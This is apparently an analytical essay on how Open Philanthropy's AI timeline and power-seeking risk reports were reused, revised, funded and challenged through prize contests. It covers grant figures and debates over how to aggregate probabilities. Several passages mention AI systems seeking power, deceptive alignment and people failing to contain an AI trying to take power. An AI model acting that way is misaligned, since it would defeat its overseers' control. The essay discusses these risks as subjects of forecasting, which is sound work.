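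The direct question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which isn't the same as when there will be enough computation to train transformative AI. The close match at 2050 is therefore weak evidence for either figure. But the exercise shows how much the model's result depends on who supplies the inputs. With a different set of reasonable people supplying some of them, its median moves from about 2050 to somewhere in the second half of the century. Every later rerun moved the median earlier instead. The tournament's five domain experts, asked the same direct question, gave 46% by 2050, almost exactly Cotra's number.

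### The uses compared

| User | Date | What they took | What it was for | How they checked or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Cotra's dates and brain comparisons | Motivation, and the main input to his own forecast | Chose a later median, 2060, by judgement |
| Hilton, for 80,000 Hours | August 2022 | An account of dangerous systems close to Carlsmith's | Ranking AI above other problems | Made his own guess of 10% from several sources |
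| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasts from 2022 | Cotra's model | A calculation | Replaced some inputs |
| Epoch AI, guide | 2022 | Cotra's model | Teaching | Added no estimates, and miscopied two weights |
| Martin and Ward | 2022 | APS systems and separate premises | Teaching | Kept the premise-by-premise method |
| GovAI and Anthropic | March and September 2023 | Davidson's account of takeoff | Talks for staff and researchers | Neither endorsed it |
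| Epoch AI, GATE | March 2025 | Cotra's training requirement | A number in a calculation | Did not adjust it for newer algorithms |
| Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Cotra's dates, and Davidson's takeoff time and mechanism | Support for planning assumptions | Compared them with other evidence |
| 80,000 Hours, new profile | July 2025 | Carlsmith's argument and both his estimates | Motivation for career choices | Dropped the probabilities for each step |

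Fewer organisations planned on the numbers than the reports' reputation suggests. The two that used Cotra's work in a calculation were both doing forecasting research. Google DeepMind planned for a range of dates that other sources already supported, and 80,000 Hours came to rely on an argument that holds even if the risk is only 1%. None of these uses was a budget, deadline or hiring plan that would have been different if Cotra had said 2040 in 2020, or if Carlsmith had said 10% in 2021.

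### Which revisions reached the users

Carlsmith's revision spread easily because he attached it to the report, so anyone who cited the arXiv version had seen that he no longer held the 5% estimate. Summaries of the report generally gave both the original and revised estimates, including *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a short account on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Fenwick and Qureshi also gave both estimates in 2025. Their text reports the rise to more than 10%, but their table lists Carlsmith at 5%, next to the reviewers' figures from 2021. They warn that many of the reviewers' views have probably changed. The page describes Carlsmith as a researcher at Coefficient Giving, so someone edited it after November 2025, but the table still has the old figures.

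Cotra published her revision as a separate forum post, so readers of the 2020 draft had to find it themselves. People who followed the forums learned of it at once, when Stein-Perlman posted the news on 3 August 2022. 80,000 Hours probably mentioned it in Hilton's profile within months. The outside summary of the profile includes the line "one report author recently revised her predictions", which fits Cotra, though it doesn't name her. Hilton was unusually well placed to hear of the revision because Cotra had commented on the profile.

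In April 2025, Google DeepMind quoted both Cotra's original median and her revised median of 2040 in a new document, two years and eight months after the revision. Its review of timelines left out the reruns by Hobbhahn and Crox, which were already public and would have supported its case for taking short timelines seriously better than the 2040 median did.

Pages written before a revision were mostly not updated. In June 2026 the summary on Cold Takes still gave a 50% chance by 2055, nearly four years after Cotra had moved her median to 2040. The figure was accurate to the report in 2021, but readers can't tell from the page that the forecast has since changed.

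Figures derived from the report are even harder to keep up to date. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an explainer for newcomers, gives Cotra's original median of 2050 and her revision to 2040, and says that Davidson's model partly supersedes hers. It also lists Karnofsky's forecast of a 50% chance by 2060 as a separate entry, and identifies him as a co-founder of GiveWell. A reader would see two independent opinions, but Karnofsky's forecast dates from 2021 and rested mainly on the version of Cotra's report that she later revised, with a cautious adjustment. The list also includes a forecast made in 2024, so whoever maintained it kept adding entries without removing Karnofsky's outdated one.

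Other organisations copied the biological anchors report's point estimates, which fit easily into a list. The bounds that Karnofsky had valued in the report would have aged better, since powerful AI arriving in the 2030s would still fall inside them.

### What lasted longer than the numbers

Some academic papers cited the power-seeking report without mentioning a probability, so they didn't have to choose between 5% and 10%. One paper on catastrophic risk from AI cites Carlsmith for the general worry that AI systems will seek power and succeed, alongside Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom. Such citations are not evidence that anyone used Carlsmith's estimate. The other works cited date from 2008 to 2014, before Carlsmith's report, so Open Philanthropy can be given only limited credit for the idea.

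Carlsmith's structure was more distinctive, and others used it without his numbers. Good Judgment's superforecasters kept all six premises and replaced every probability. The 2025 profile retained Hilton's description of dangerous AI, in the form of long-term goals, situational awareness and advanced capabilities, but dropped the 10% estimate beside it. The structure is useful even to people who disagree about the answer.

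The concept of effective compute has also remained in use, but with different growth rates. Google DeepMind attributed past progress to growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency, and expected all three to keep growing at close to their recent pace until 2030. For algorithms, it used a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, whereas Cotra had assumed two to three and a half years. It therefore kept her kind of reasoning but replaced the input most responsible for making her forecast too late.

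Open Philanthropy didn't invent that way of thinking either. Google DeepMind traced it to Moravec in the 1990s, to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, and to measurements by OpenAI's staff, including the study by Hernandez and Brown that Cotra had relied on. Davidson's contribution is easier to identify, because Google DeepMind used his term for runaway software progress and his measure of takeoff.

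The brain comparisons themselves have lasted least well, and GATE is the main recent model that still depends on them.

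## Whether Open Philanthropy's grants followed the reports

Open Philanthropy commissioned the reports to help it decide where to give money, so its own grants are where the estimates are most likely to have had an effect. Yudkowsky believes the effect was large and harmful. In December 2025 he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* and invited insiders to prove him wrong. The post criticized Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

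### The accusation and its test

Yudkowsky claimed that before ChatGPT came out, Open Philanthropy expected AGI in about thirty years and put the chance of ruin at 10% or less. He thought both beliefs came from bad reasoning and were "in control of funding". His main evidence was his conversations with staff, who had called Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports representative. They had also told him that his institute, MIRI, should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those reports' premises and should address those premises when making its case. He also recalled that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI later than she did.

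He said that to change his mind, someone would have to show that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the risk had real power over large sums, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Tolerating dissent at talks and parties didn't count, nor did forum posts by mid-level staff.

He also gave no credit for public statements that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared making them to being an expensively dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down as early as next week, while someone else is getting people to the lifeboats. His position excludes much of the defence of Open Philanthropy, which depends on how the organisation acted on that 10%.

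### What insiders answered

The former CHAI researcher who accepted "about thirty years" and "about 10%" as a fair summary of the organisation around 2020 is almost certainly Rohin Shah, since the researcher refers to a 2019 interview with AI Impacts as his own. In that interview, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August, Shah was a doctoral student at CHAI and put the chance of AI causing human extinction at very roughly 10%, even without extra work to prevent it.

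Shah denied that these beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research. He argued that funders almost always prefer to act on the scenarios in which AI comes sooner and is more dangerous, because those are easier to influence. He was less sure about grants for warning the public, but he didn't recall many such projects that were ready for funding in 2020.

Shah pointed readers to a fuller version of the argument by "Buck", presumably Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris thought that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. He said that many staff held such views, and that many decisions would have gone differently if Open Philanthropy had acted on the assumption that AI was over thirty years away and the risk was below 10%. He had thought Carlsmith's report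 "silly" when it came out, and believed that most people working on the AI grants put the risk higher than the report's estimate.

Shlegeris admitted that he had given evidence only for the part about timelines. Both he and Shah had worked at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, so they knew it more closely than most people did and had some reason to think well of it.

Four Open Philanthropy staff answered a 2021 survey of people working on AI risk. They put the chance that misaligned AI would make the future drastically worse than it could have been at 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. Their estimates cover more than extinction, and four volunteers can't represent the whole staff, but three of the four estimates were far above the figure that Yudkowsky thought guided Open Philanthropy.

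Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, also replied. He said his published median of 2060 best reflected his views in 2021 and for several years before. He now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031, and he accepted that his earlier dates might count as bad forecasts. In his defence, he said he knew of very few people whose equally specific forecasts looked more accurate, though he acknowledged that Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth in one of their exchanges.

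In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. When a reader later quoted this, Karnofsky agreed with the reader and said he had held that view for most of the period in dispute.

Karnofsky's views are better evidence about Open Philanthropy's grants than either report, because he had written that it deliberately gave a few key people, including him, major weight in choosing its strategies and grants. Yudkowsky was right that the leadership leaned toward later timelines than Cotra, but wrong about how much risk they saw, at least in Karnofsky's case. Karnofsky's lowest estimate of the risk was as high as the top of the range Yudkowsky attributed to the leadership.

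### Oxford, and the views that stayed private

Yudkowsky had also accused "Oxford EA". The philosopher Toby Ord replied on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* with numbers from a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Eight staff had each drawn a probability curve for the arrival of AGI without seeing the others' answers. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, which puts the middle of the group at 2034. These forecasts are good evidence about Oxford, but the institute didn't decide Open Philanthropy's grants.

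William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, said he had been wrong about timelines. He recalled that in 2017 many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected AI in ten to twenty years, and that people around the organisation generally had shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report.

A LessWrong commenter recalled a private 2018 talk by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If the memory is accurate, it counts against one half of Yudkowsky's charge and supports the other, because people with shorter timelines had influence but readers of Open Philanthropy's published work weren't hearing from them.

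The public record of what Open Philanthropy promoted is mixed. The organisation kept a list of its staff's key writings on AI, which includes the timelines report, the takeoff report and a 2022 essay by Cotra arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover. But the list has entries from 2023, so it isn't evidence of what the organisation was promoting before ChatGPT. Shah offered the takeoff report as an example of a shorter forecast. Davidson had nearly finished it before ChatGPT but published it afterwards, so it came after Yudkowsky's deadline. Shlegeris answered, correctly, that Open Philanthropy had publicly urged people to plan for AI within thirty years, but Yudkowsky had already said that wouldn't satisfy him.

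### Why a 2050 median can justify acting on 2036

The belief that Open Philanthropy tied most explicitly to its priorities predates all the reports. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. He wrote that AI would probably still be one of the organisation's causes without that belief, but that holding it was "important to prioritize the cause as highly as we're planning to". In a later note defining transformative AI, Open Philanthropy restated the estimate as at least 10% by 2036 and called the view very contentious.

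Someone who thinks AI will probably arrive after 2050 can still reasonably spend most of an AI budget preparing for, say, a 10% chance that it comes by 2036. A grant made today may do more good if AI comes early, because few other people will have had time to work on the problem. If AI comes late, researchers will have decades to do the same work, probably with more money and a better idea of what the systems look like, and much of today's research may be obsolete.

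Let p be the chance that AI comes early, and let k be the number of times more good a grant does in that case than if AI comes late. The share of the grant's expected benefit that comes from the early scenario is

share = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

With p at 10%, the early scenario accounts for half the benefit when k is 9. A grantmaker who thinks k is larger than that should choose mostly projects that would help if AI came soon, even though they expect it not to. The threshold falls quickly as the early date becomes more likely:

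| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | Whose estimate | Value of k at which the early scenario supplies half the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Karnofsky, 2016 (his minimum) | 9 |
| 15% | Cotra, 2020 | 5.7 |
| 35% | Cotra, 2022 | 1.9 |

Nobody has measured k, but Shlegeris and Shah in effect reported that grantmakers thought it was high. If so, Cotra's 2020 report gave them little reason to change course. Her median estimate drew most of the attention, but the 15% chance she gave transformative AI by 2036 was in line with what Karnofsky had assumed since 2016.

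The Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI x-risk timelines* used similar reasoning to press for more action. It proposed that forecasters lead with the year by which AI has a 10% chance of arriving, because relying on the median risks everyone's lives. It borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's analogy that if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing in the next ten to fifteen years, humanity would be doing far more than it was doing about AI.

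Karnofsky argued more generally that good decisions don't always need good forecasts. A trader, for example, focuses on whether to buy a stock and how to hedge against losses, and works much less hard on forecasting the full range of prices it might reach. He said he had spent significant time at Open Philanthropy asking what it should do if it had ten years, five years or three. He thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and some thought the goal was to give away as much money as possible.

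This is a good defence of how Open Philanthropy divided its AI budget, but a weaker defence of the budget's size. Karnofsky said that the priority he gave AI depended on how likely early AI was. Other things being equal, a funder who thinks early AI is three times as likely should expect three times as much good from preparing for it, and should move money from other causes. The difference between a 5% and a 50% chance of catastrophe also matters when choosing between AI safety and malaria vaccines, even if it doesn't when choosing between two alignment projects.

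Yudkowsky argued instead that when funders tell researchers that AI is probably many years away and probably won't kill everyone, but that they would like some papers just in case, they tend to get papers that do more harm than good. Shlegeris asked whether this meant that his own evidence wouldn't change Yudkowsky's mind even if it were right. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky had started by asking which beliefs controlled the money, and this reply was about whether the work was any good.

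### What the grants show

MIRI is the obvious test case, since Yudkowsky was describing its dealings with Open Philanthropy. According to a commenter on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have granted MIRI anything between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and chose the lower figure for the signal it would send. The commenter had also heard that academics consulted by Open Philanthropy dismissed MIRI's staff as cranks, and that Open Philanthropy worried about its own credibility. Another reader objected that not wanting to look like MIRI's champion is different from wanting others to ignore MIRI.

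That $500,000 grant dates from 2016, four years before Cotra's draft, so the reports can't have influenced it. The reason given was about reputation, not when AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017 and about $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Its support rose from $1.25 million a year to nearly $4 million, with the biggest increase coming shortly before the timelines report became public. Open Philanthropy might have given much more if it had shared MIRI's views, but it had not dismissed MIRI for disagreeing.

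Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is harder to interpret. It came with a board seat, which Karnofsky said would help with the company's governance at a crucial early time. Paying for influence over a young AI company makes most sense if that company might build something important fairly soon. But one of Yudkowsky's critics pointed out that the grant could equally be explained by a belief in long timelines, a belief in short ones, or the skill of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at persuading people to give him money.

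*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) is a rough count made in a few hours from the grant database. It puts technical AI safety grants at $28 million in 2024, up to late October. About 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Technical funding had peaked in 2022, and excluding evaluations it had fallen by about 80% since then. Those figures imply that grants for everything else fell from roughly $45 million in 2022 to about $9 million in 2024, up to late October.

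Technical grants shrank after Cotra shortened her timelines in August 2022, though they should have grown if they had followed her estimates in any simple way.

Factors other than the reports may also have affected the grants. Open Philanthropy reported that its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered half of the loss, and Karnofsky stepped down as its chief executive to work on AI safety full time. Favaloro, who made its technical safety grants, blamed a shortage of people to assess proposals, which was partly due to trouble hiring technical grantmakers. The team also looked for opportunities it was missing and was somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects that were ready to fund.

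Total AI safety funding has since risen steeply, and Manifund's figure for 2025 alone is higher than an earlier estimate for all the years up to 2023. But by 2025 almost everyone's timelines had shortened and many more organisations were asking for money, so the increase is weak evidence of any one report's influence.

Most of the organisation's grant pages give the recipient, the amount and a line or two about the purpose, but not the grantmaker's median AI timeline or risk estimate. The database is also incomplete. One commenter searched it for the forecasting work of Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy, found nothing, and concluded that someone else had probably paid. Steinhardt replied that Open Philanthropy had funded it, apparently by paying the forecasting company directly.

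### Whether applicants told the funder what it wanted to hear

Yudkowsky suspected that researchers knew "where their bread is buttered" and that Open Philanthropy chose people who already agreed with it, so that the views it paid for drifted towards its own even if nobody lied. This is his most serious charge and the hardest to check.

Shah said that the organisation worked hard to prevent this. While he was at CHAI, he asked someone from Open Philanthropy what they believed about some question, and they refused to tell him because they didn't want grantees to overfit to their views. He found this frustrating and argued that his group was too opinionated to copy anyone. His account is hard to reconcile with the one in which staff told MIRI which premises to address, but both are recollections and may describe different people in different years.

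Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the organisation turns down the vast majority of opportunities it comes across, and that the reason can't be inferred from a rejection alone. A critic replied that applicants respond to the pattern anyway. The critic said Good Ventures had very little interest in funding right-of-centre groups, and that this discouraged some founders whatever the individual grantmakers thought. The same could happen with timelines, but nobody in either discussion named a researcher who had changed a forecast to win a grant.

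Yudkowsky suggested that superforecasters had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear when they gave AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter replied that the superforecasters had given AI at least a 5% chance in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. More importantly, they were far more sceptical than Open Philanthropy, and would have forecast much more spending on AI training if they had been trying to please it. In 2020 Cotra had expected a $1 billion training run in 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050.

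Yudkowsky partly accepted this, and said he should give more weight to the possibility that the forecasters were honest and simply bad at predicting AI. But he also proposed that Open Philanthropy had quietly wanted disagreement that favored later dates and lower risk, and he cited the winners of its essay contest as further evidence. The commenter replied that one could just as easily claim that a funder wants its forecasters to sound more extreme than it does, so that its own view looks moderate. Since the funder's motives could be used to explain either result, the actual result is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's proposal.

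Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, thought the reports were an earnest attempt to find out what was true and to let others argue with the findings. He considered it a secondary problem that the writers worked for a large funder. Yudkowsky agreed that the writers were earnest, but complained that it is very hard to keep one's beliefs about AI free of what "plays well with our funders and friends", and that Open Philanthropy hadn't realised how hard it was.

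He said he had thought Open Philanthropy a lost cause and hadn't engaged with it much, but he didn't claim to have changed his views to suit the funder. Researchers who reacted as he did, but whose institutes never applied, would not appear in the grant database.

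## The prize contests that invited challenges to the estimates

Yudkowsky suspected that funding had led researchers to agree with their funder. In 2022 and 2023, two funders offered prizes to people who could show that estimates like Cotra's and Carlsmith's were wrong.

### A $1.5 million argument

The FTX Future Fund made the larger offer in September 2022. Nick Beckstead, who had prompted Davidson's first report while working at Open Philanthropy, set out the terms in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022). He wrote that the fund's interest in AI rested on difficult judgement calls that outsiders hadn't examined enough, and that better answers would change how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. He strongly suspected that at least one of three things was true: the concern about AI was "a misguided sideshow", it deserved even more money, or the fund was working on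 the wrong parts of the problem.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it leads to extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

Anyone whose published analysis moved one of these probabilities to a set threshold would win $500,000. The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving the catastrophe figure or the 2043 figure below 3% or above 75%. The contest also offered $200,000 prizes for a new standard reference or a standard critique, and Beckstead named Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports as past work that would have earned the reference prize.

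The probabilities were Beckstead's own, not necessarily the fund's. For the risk of catastrophe he relied on Carlsmith, whose estimates he found reasonable but perhaps somewhat low. Assuming dangerous systems will be feasible by 2070 raises Carlsmith's 5% to 8% and his revised figure of over 10% to more than 15%, close to Beckstead's number. For the date of AGI, Beckstead cited Davidson's 8% by 2036 and said his own guess about the computation AGI needs was similar to Cotra's. He said he cited Open Philanthropy so heavily because it had done great work and because "I'm familiar with it". Anyone trying to change his mind was therefore largely arguing against Open Philanthropy's reports.

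The fund's staff would judge the entries but didn't promise to read them all. As a check, Good Judgment would choose a panel of superforecasters, who could recommend an award of at least $200,000 for a contestant the fund had wrongly passed over.

One commenter doubted that criticism would persuade the fund, which still relied on Davidson's reports despite harsh reviews from academics. Hanson had warned that the model behind the 8% was least trustworthy for low probabilities, which were mainly what it produced. Vollrath, an economist, had put the chance of explosive growth at "Like 0% low". The commenter said that potential entrants needed to know why such reviews hadn't persuaded the fund. Someone, evidently Davidson, replied that several reviewers had praised the work, and that some had objected to its precision without calling the estimates too high. That is fair to some of the reviews,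 but it doesn't explain what would have changed Beckstead's mind.

Another commenter disliked the thresholds because two essays that each moved Beckstead halfway to one might earn nothing, or the second might take the whole prize. Someone replied that small changes of belief are worth much less than large ones because they rarely change a decision.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid.

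### Open Philanthropy's smaller contest

Open Philanthropy said that same month that it would run its own contest, partly so people who had already started essays wouldn't waste their work. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) opened it in March with *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. They kept two of Beckstead's questions, on AGI by 2043 and on catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, and accepted anything first published since the day he announced his prize. The prizes totaled $225,000, less than a sixth of his largest single award.

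Open Philanthropy used a panel of judges from its own long-term and global health teams. It kept their names secret so that nobody could write for one judge's beliefs. The judges' probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on whether it clarified the underlying concepts.

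Thorstad, who had given the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, asked for a broader judging panel because Open Philanthropy held strong and unusual views about AI. An organiser replied that staff had considered outside judges but decided that outsiders would find it harder to represent Open Philanthropy's point of view. Thorstad answered that using staff was a good way to find arguments that Open Philanthropy found compelling, but a poor way to find arguments that were actually compelling. Only the staff could say what had changed their minds, but their verdict is weak evidence about which essays were right.

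### Which way the winners argued

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners that September.

| Prize | Author | Essay | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | *AGI and the EMH* | Later AI |
| $50,000 | Pope | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* | Lower risk |
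| $37,500 | Wheaton | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* | Lower risk |
| $37,500 | Freitas-Groff | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* | Lower risk, going by Schukraft's description of the winners as a group |
| $25,000 | Cohen | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* | Lower risk |
| $25,000 | Bates | *'Dissolving' AI Risk* | Lower risk |

Halperin and his co-authors argued from interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within thirty years, they would have less reason to save, and long-term rates would be high. Rates weren't high, so either the markets were wrong or such AI wasn't close. Pope disputed the idea, associated with Soares, that an AI system could take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly leap ahead of the methods keeping it aligned, much as human abilities leapt ahead during evolution. He argued that the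 human leap came from features of evolution that AI training doesn't share.

Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its tournament, calling the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk from AI far lower than the experts did. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute the previous December.

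Yudkowsky objected that all the prize money went to critiques arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, and he was right about the results. If the entries had been evenly split and the judges indifferent to direction, the chance of six sceptical winners would have been 1 in 64. Nobody has published a count of the entries by direction, but at least one serious entry, Hobbhahn's rerun of Cotra's model, pointed to shorter timelines. It gave a median of about 2036 and won nothing.

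A reader asked whether the results meant that Open Philanthropy was now less worried. Schukraft replied that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their worldview, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges. This explanation is incomplete, because a challenge could also argue that the judges' estimates were too low. Hobbhahn's median implied a better than even chance of AGI by 2043, higher than any judge's estimate.

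The scoring rules suggest a better explanation. They rewarded considerations that were new to the judges, who worked among people who had argued for years that the risk was high, so a pessimistic essay had to say something those people hadn't. Schukraft also wrote that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. Yudkowsky's suspicion that the judges found sceptical arguments more comfortable may still be right.

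Yudkowsky also criticized the judges because events had since gone against the winning essays. But they were judging arguments, and a good argument can have a false conclusion. Only one of the six essays was about timelines, and it won less than a quarter of the prize money. Opinion has since moved against its conclusion. The other five were about risk, which events haven't settled, and Open Philanthropy's leaders haven't all become more worried. Karnofsky, who once called any estimate of the chance of AI takeover between 10% and 90% reasonable, said in reply to Yudkowsky that he would now lower the top of that range, perhaps to around 50%. Yudkowsky also said that the result had been predictable, but he said so two years after the winners were announced.

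Readers disagreed about the quality of the winning entries, which weakens the defence that the judges rewarded quality. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay and was confused that the essay ranked so highly. Another reader thought it was obvious, even without looking at interest rates, that markets weren't expecting AGI. Ted Sanders, who had entered the contest, defended the essay by arguing that investors have strong financial reasons to be right, though he conceded that they had recently mispriced Nvidia. After what he admitted was only a shallow reading, Stein-Perlman called Bates's approach "methodologically doomed" and two of the other winners very weak evidence.

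### Replacing single numbers with a spread

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates adapted Carlsmith's six premises. Because the contest question assumed that AGI would exist, Bates replaced the premise about timelines with the condition that nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic, which separates loss of control from misuse. Bates then surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

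Bates argued that multiplying six single numbers hides how much people disagree about each one. Suppose two people estimate the probability of each premise, one always saying 90% and the other 30%. The average estimate is 60%, and six of those multiply to 4.7%. A simulation that picks one of the two estimates at random for each premise, multiplies the six, and repeats this thousands of times still averages 4.7%, because the choices are independent. But the most common result comes from three high estimates and three low ones, which multiply to only 2% (0.9³ × 0.3³).

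A low answer reduces the product by more than high answers can make up for. After four answers of 60%, a single answer of 10% brings the product down to about 1%, and answering 100% on the last premise leaves it there. A few runs with almost no low answers keep the average up. In the example, the 11% of runs with at most one low answer account for more than half of the average.

Bates borrowed the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who used it in 2018 to study why people see no aliens when plausible estimates imply many civilisations. If there is an even chance of ten billion civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but it would not be surprising to see none.

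With 5,000 runs on the survey answers, about half gave a risk below 3%, while around one in twenty gave 50% or more. The result depends heavily on how one summarises it:

| Calculation from the survey | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Multiply the average answer for each premise | 18.7% |
| Random mixtures of answers, simple average | 9.7% |
| Random mixtures, middle result | about 3% |
| Random mixtures, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
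| Each person's own answers multiplied, simple average | about 17% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied, geometric mean of odds | about 2.3% |

The geometric mean of odds is an average in which an answer of 0.1% has as much pull as one of 99.9%. Bates used it for the 1.6% headline and for the averages behind the 18.7%, which is why the top two rows differ. Multiplying simple averages of the answers would have given a result close to 9.7%.

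A funder deciding what prevention is worth needs the simple average of the simulations, which is 9.7%. Someone who believes the simulations should value a bet that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens at 9.7 cents, no matter how many of the runs fall below 3%. Under Beckstead's rules, an estimate of 1.6% would have been low enough for the $1.5 million prize, while 9.7% would have been too high even for the 7% threshold.

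Jaime Sevilla of Epoch defended the geometric mean of odds, which he said has the best record for combining forecasts of complex events. He thought the essay's real fault was treating the answers as independent. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect society to respond badly. If one person in the example gave all the 90% answers and the other all the 30% answers, their overall estimates would be 53% and 0.07%, and the simple average would be 27% instead of 4.7%.

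Sevilla would have multiplied each person's own answers and then combined the results. When Bates did this in a discussion with readers, the simple average rose to about 17%, slightly above Beckstead's 15%, while the geometric mean of odds stayed low, at about 2.3%. The same survey can therefore leave Beckstead's estimate roughly unchanged or cut it to about a sixth, depending on the averaging method. The estimates of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers show a similar gap between median and average, without any simulation.

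Bates's practical advice doesn't depend on that choice. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, a funder should pay to find out which. Bates thought the most useful question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. The self-described experts put the chance that people would fail at 76% and the whole group put it at 57%, the widest gap on any premise. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most on this premise.

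### What changed afterwards

Schukraft wrote that the winning entries hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", and that Open Philanthropy had no single view to change. Another reader asked whether any essay had changed a panellist's estimate in the ways the rules described, and how. Nobody answered in that discussion. Mowshowitz complained that other people couldn't make much use of the results without knowing which points the judges had found useful.

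Neither contest led its funder to change a published estimate. The Future Fund closed before it could judge the entries, and Open Philanthropy announced its winners without giving updated estimates for the panel. The superforecasting exercise that the Future Fund had prompted had the clearest effect on one of the reports' authors, moving Carlsmith somewhat towards a lower estimate.

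## Merit, deference and convenience as explanations for the reuse

Neither contest changed its funder's published figures, and by then other people had been using those figures as a starting point for two or three years. They may have reused the reports because these were the best arguments anyone had written down, or because they simply trusted the people who wrote them. They may also have done so because a respectable organisation could repeat the conclusions without embarrassment, or because the length and graphs made the reports look sounder than they were. Most users probably had more than one of these reasons, but each explanation implies something different about what people copied and when they would stop.

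### The best argument available

If merit explains the reuse, the people who studied the reports most closely should have kept the most of their content. Rohin Shah made the case for merit in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where he called forecasts like the timelines report's "the worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches". He thought such a forecast should change a reader's mind more than any other argument he knew of, including an informed hunch about how close AGI was. He also admitted that it was "kind of a crazy argument" in absolute terms.

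Another participant asked whether a crazy argument should change anyone's mind much, even if it is the best one available. People can produce crazy arguments for any date, so the existence of one for 2050 is hardly evidence for 2050. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to AI arriving in some period and then reads an argument for it. If such an argument is three times as likely to appear when its conclusion is true as when it is false, the reader should move to 43%, but if it is only 1.1 times as likely, the reader should move to 22%.

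Shah replied that someone who starts with almost no view can reasonably shift their beliefs a lot in response to weak evidence. But he thought it would usually be a mistake to adopt the resulting distribution directly, to stop looking for other arguments, or to do things that would be seriously harmful if the truth were somewhat different. Anyone who copied a median of 2050 into a plan was going against this advice, even if they agreed with Shah about the report.

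Kokotajlo praised the timelines report even more highly. He called it the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines and said all discussion of the subject should begin there. He compared Cotra's model to a climate model, and the alternatives to extending a temperature graph or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. Rather than average her answer with answers from other methods, he wanted forecasters to derive their dates from variations on her model, which was flexible enough for people who disagreed with her. Someone who thought data was the bottleneck, for instance, could raise the training requirement and make it fall more slowly.

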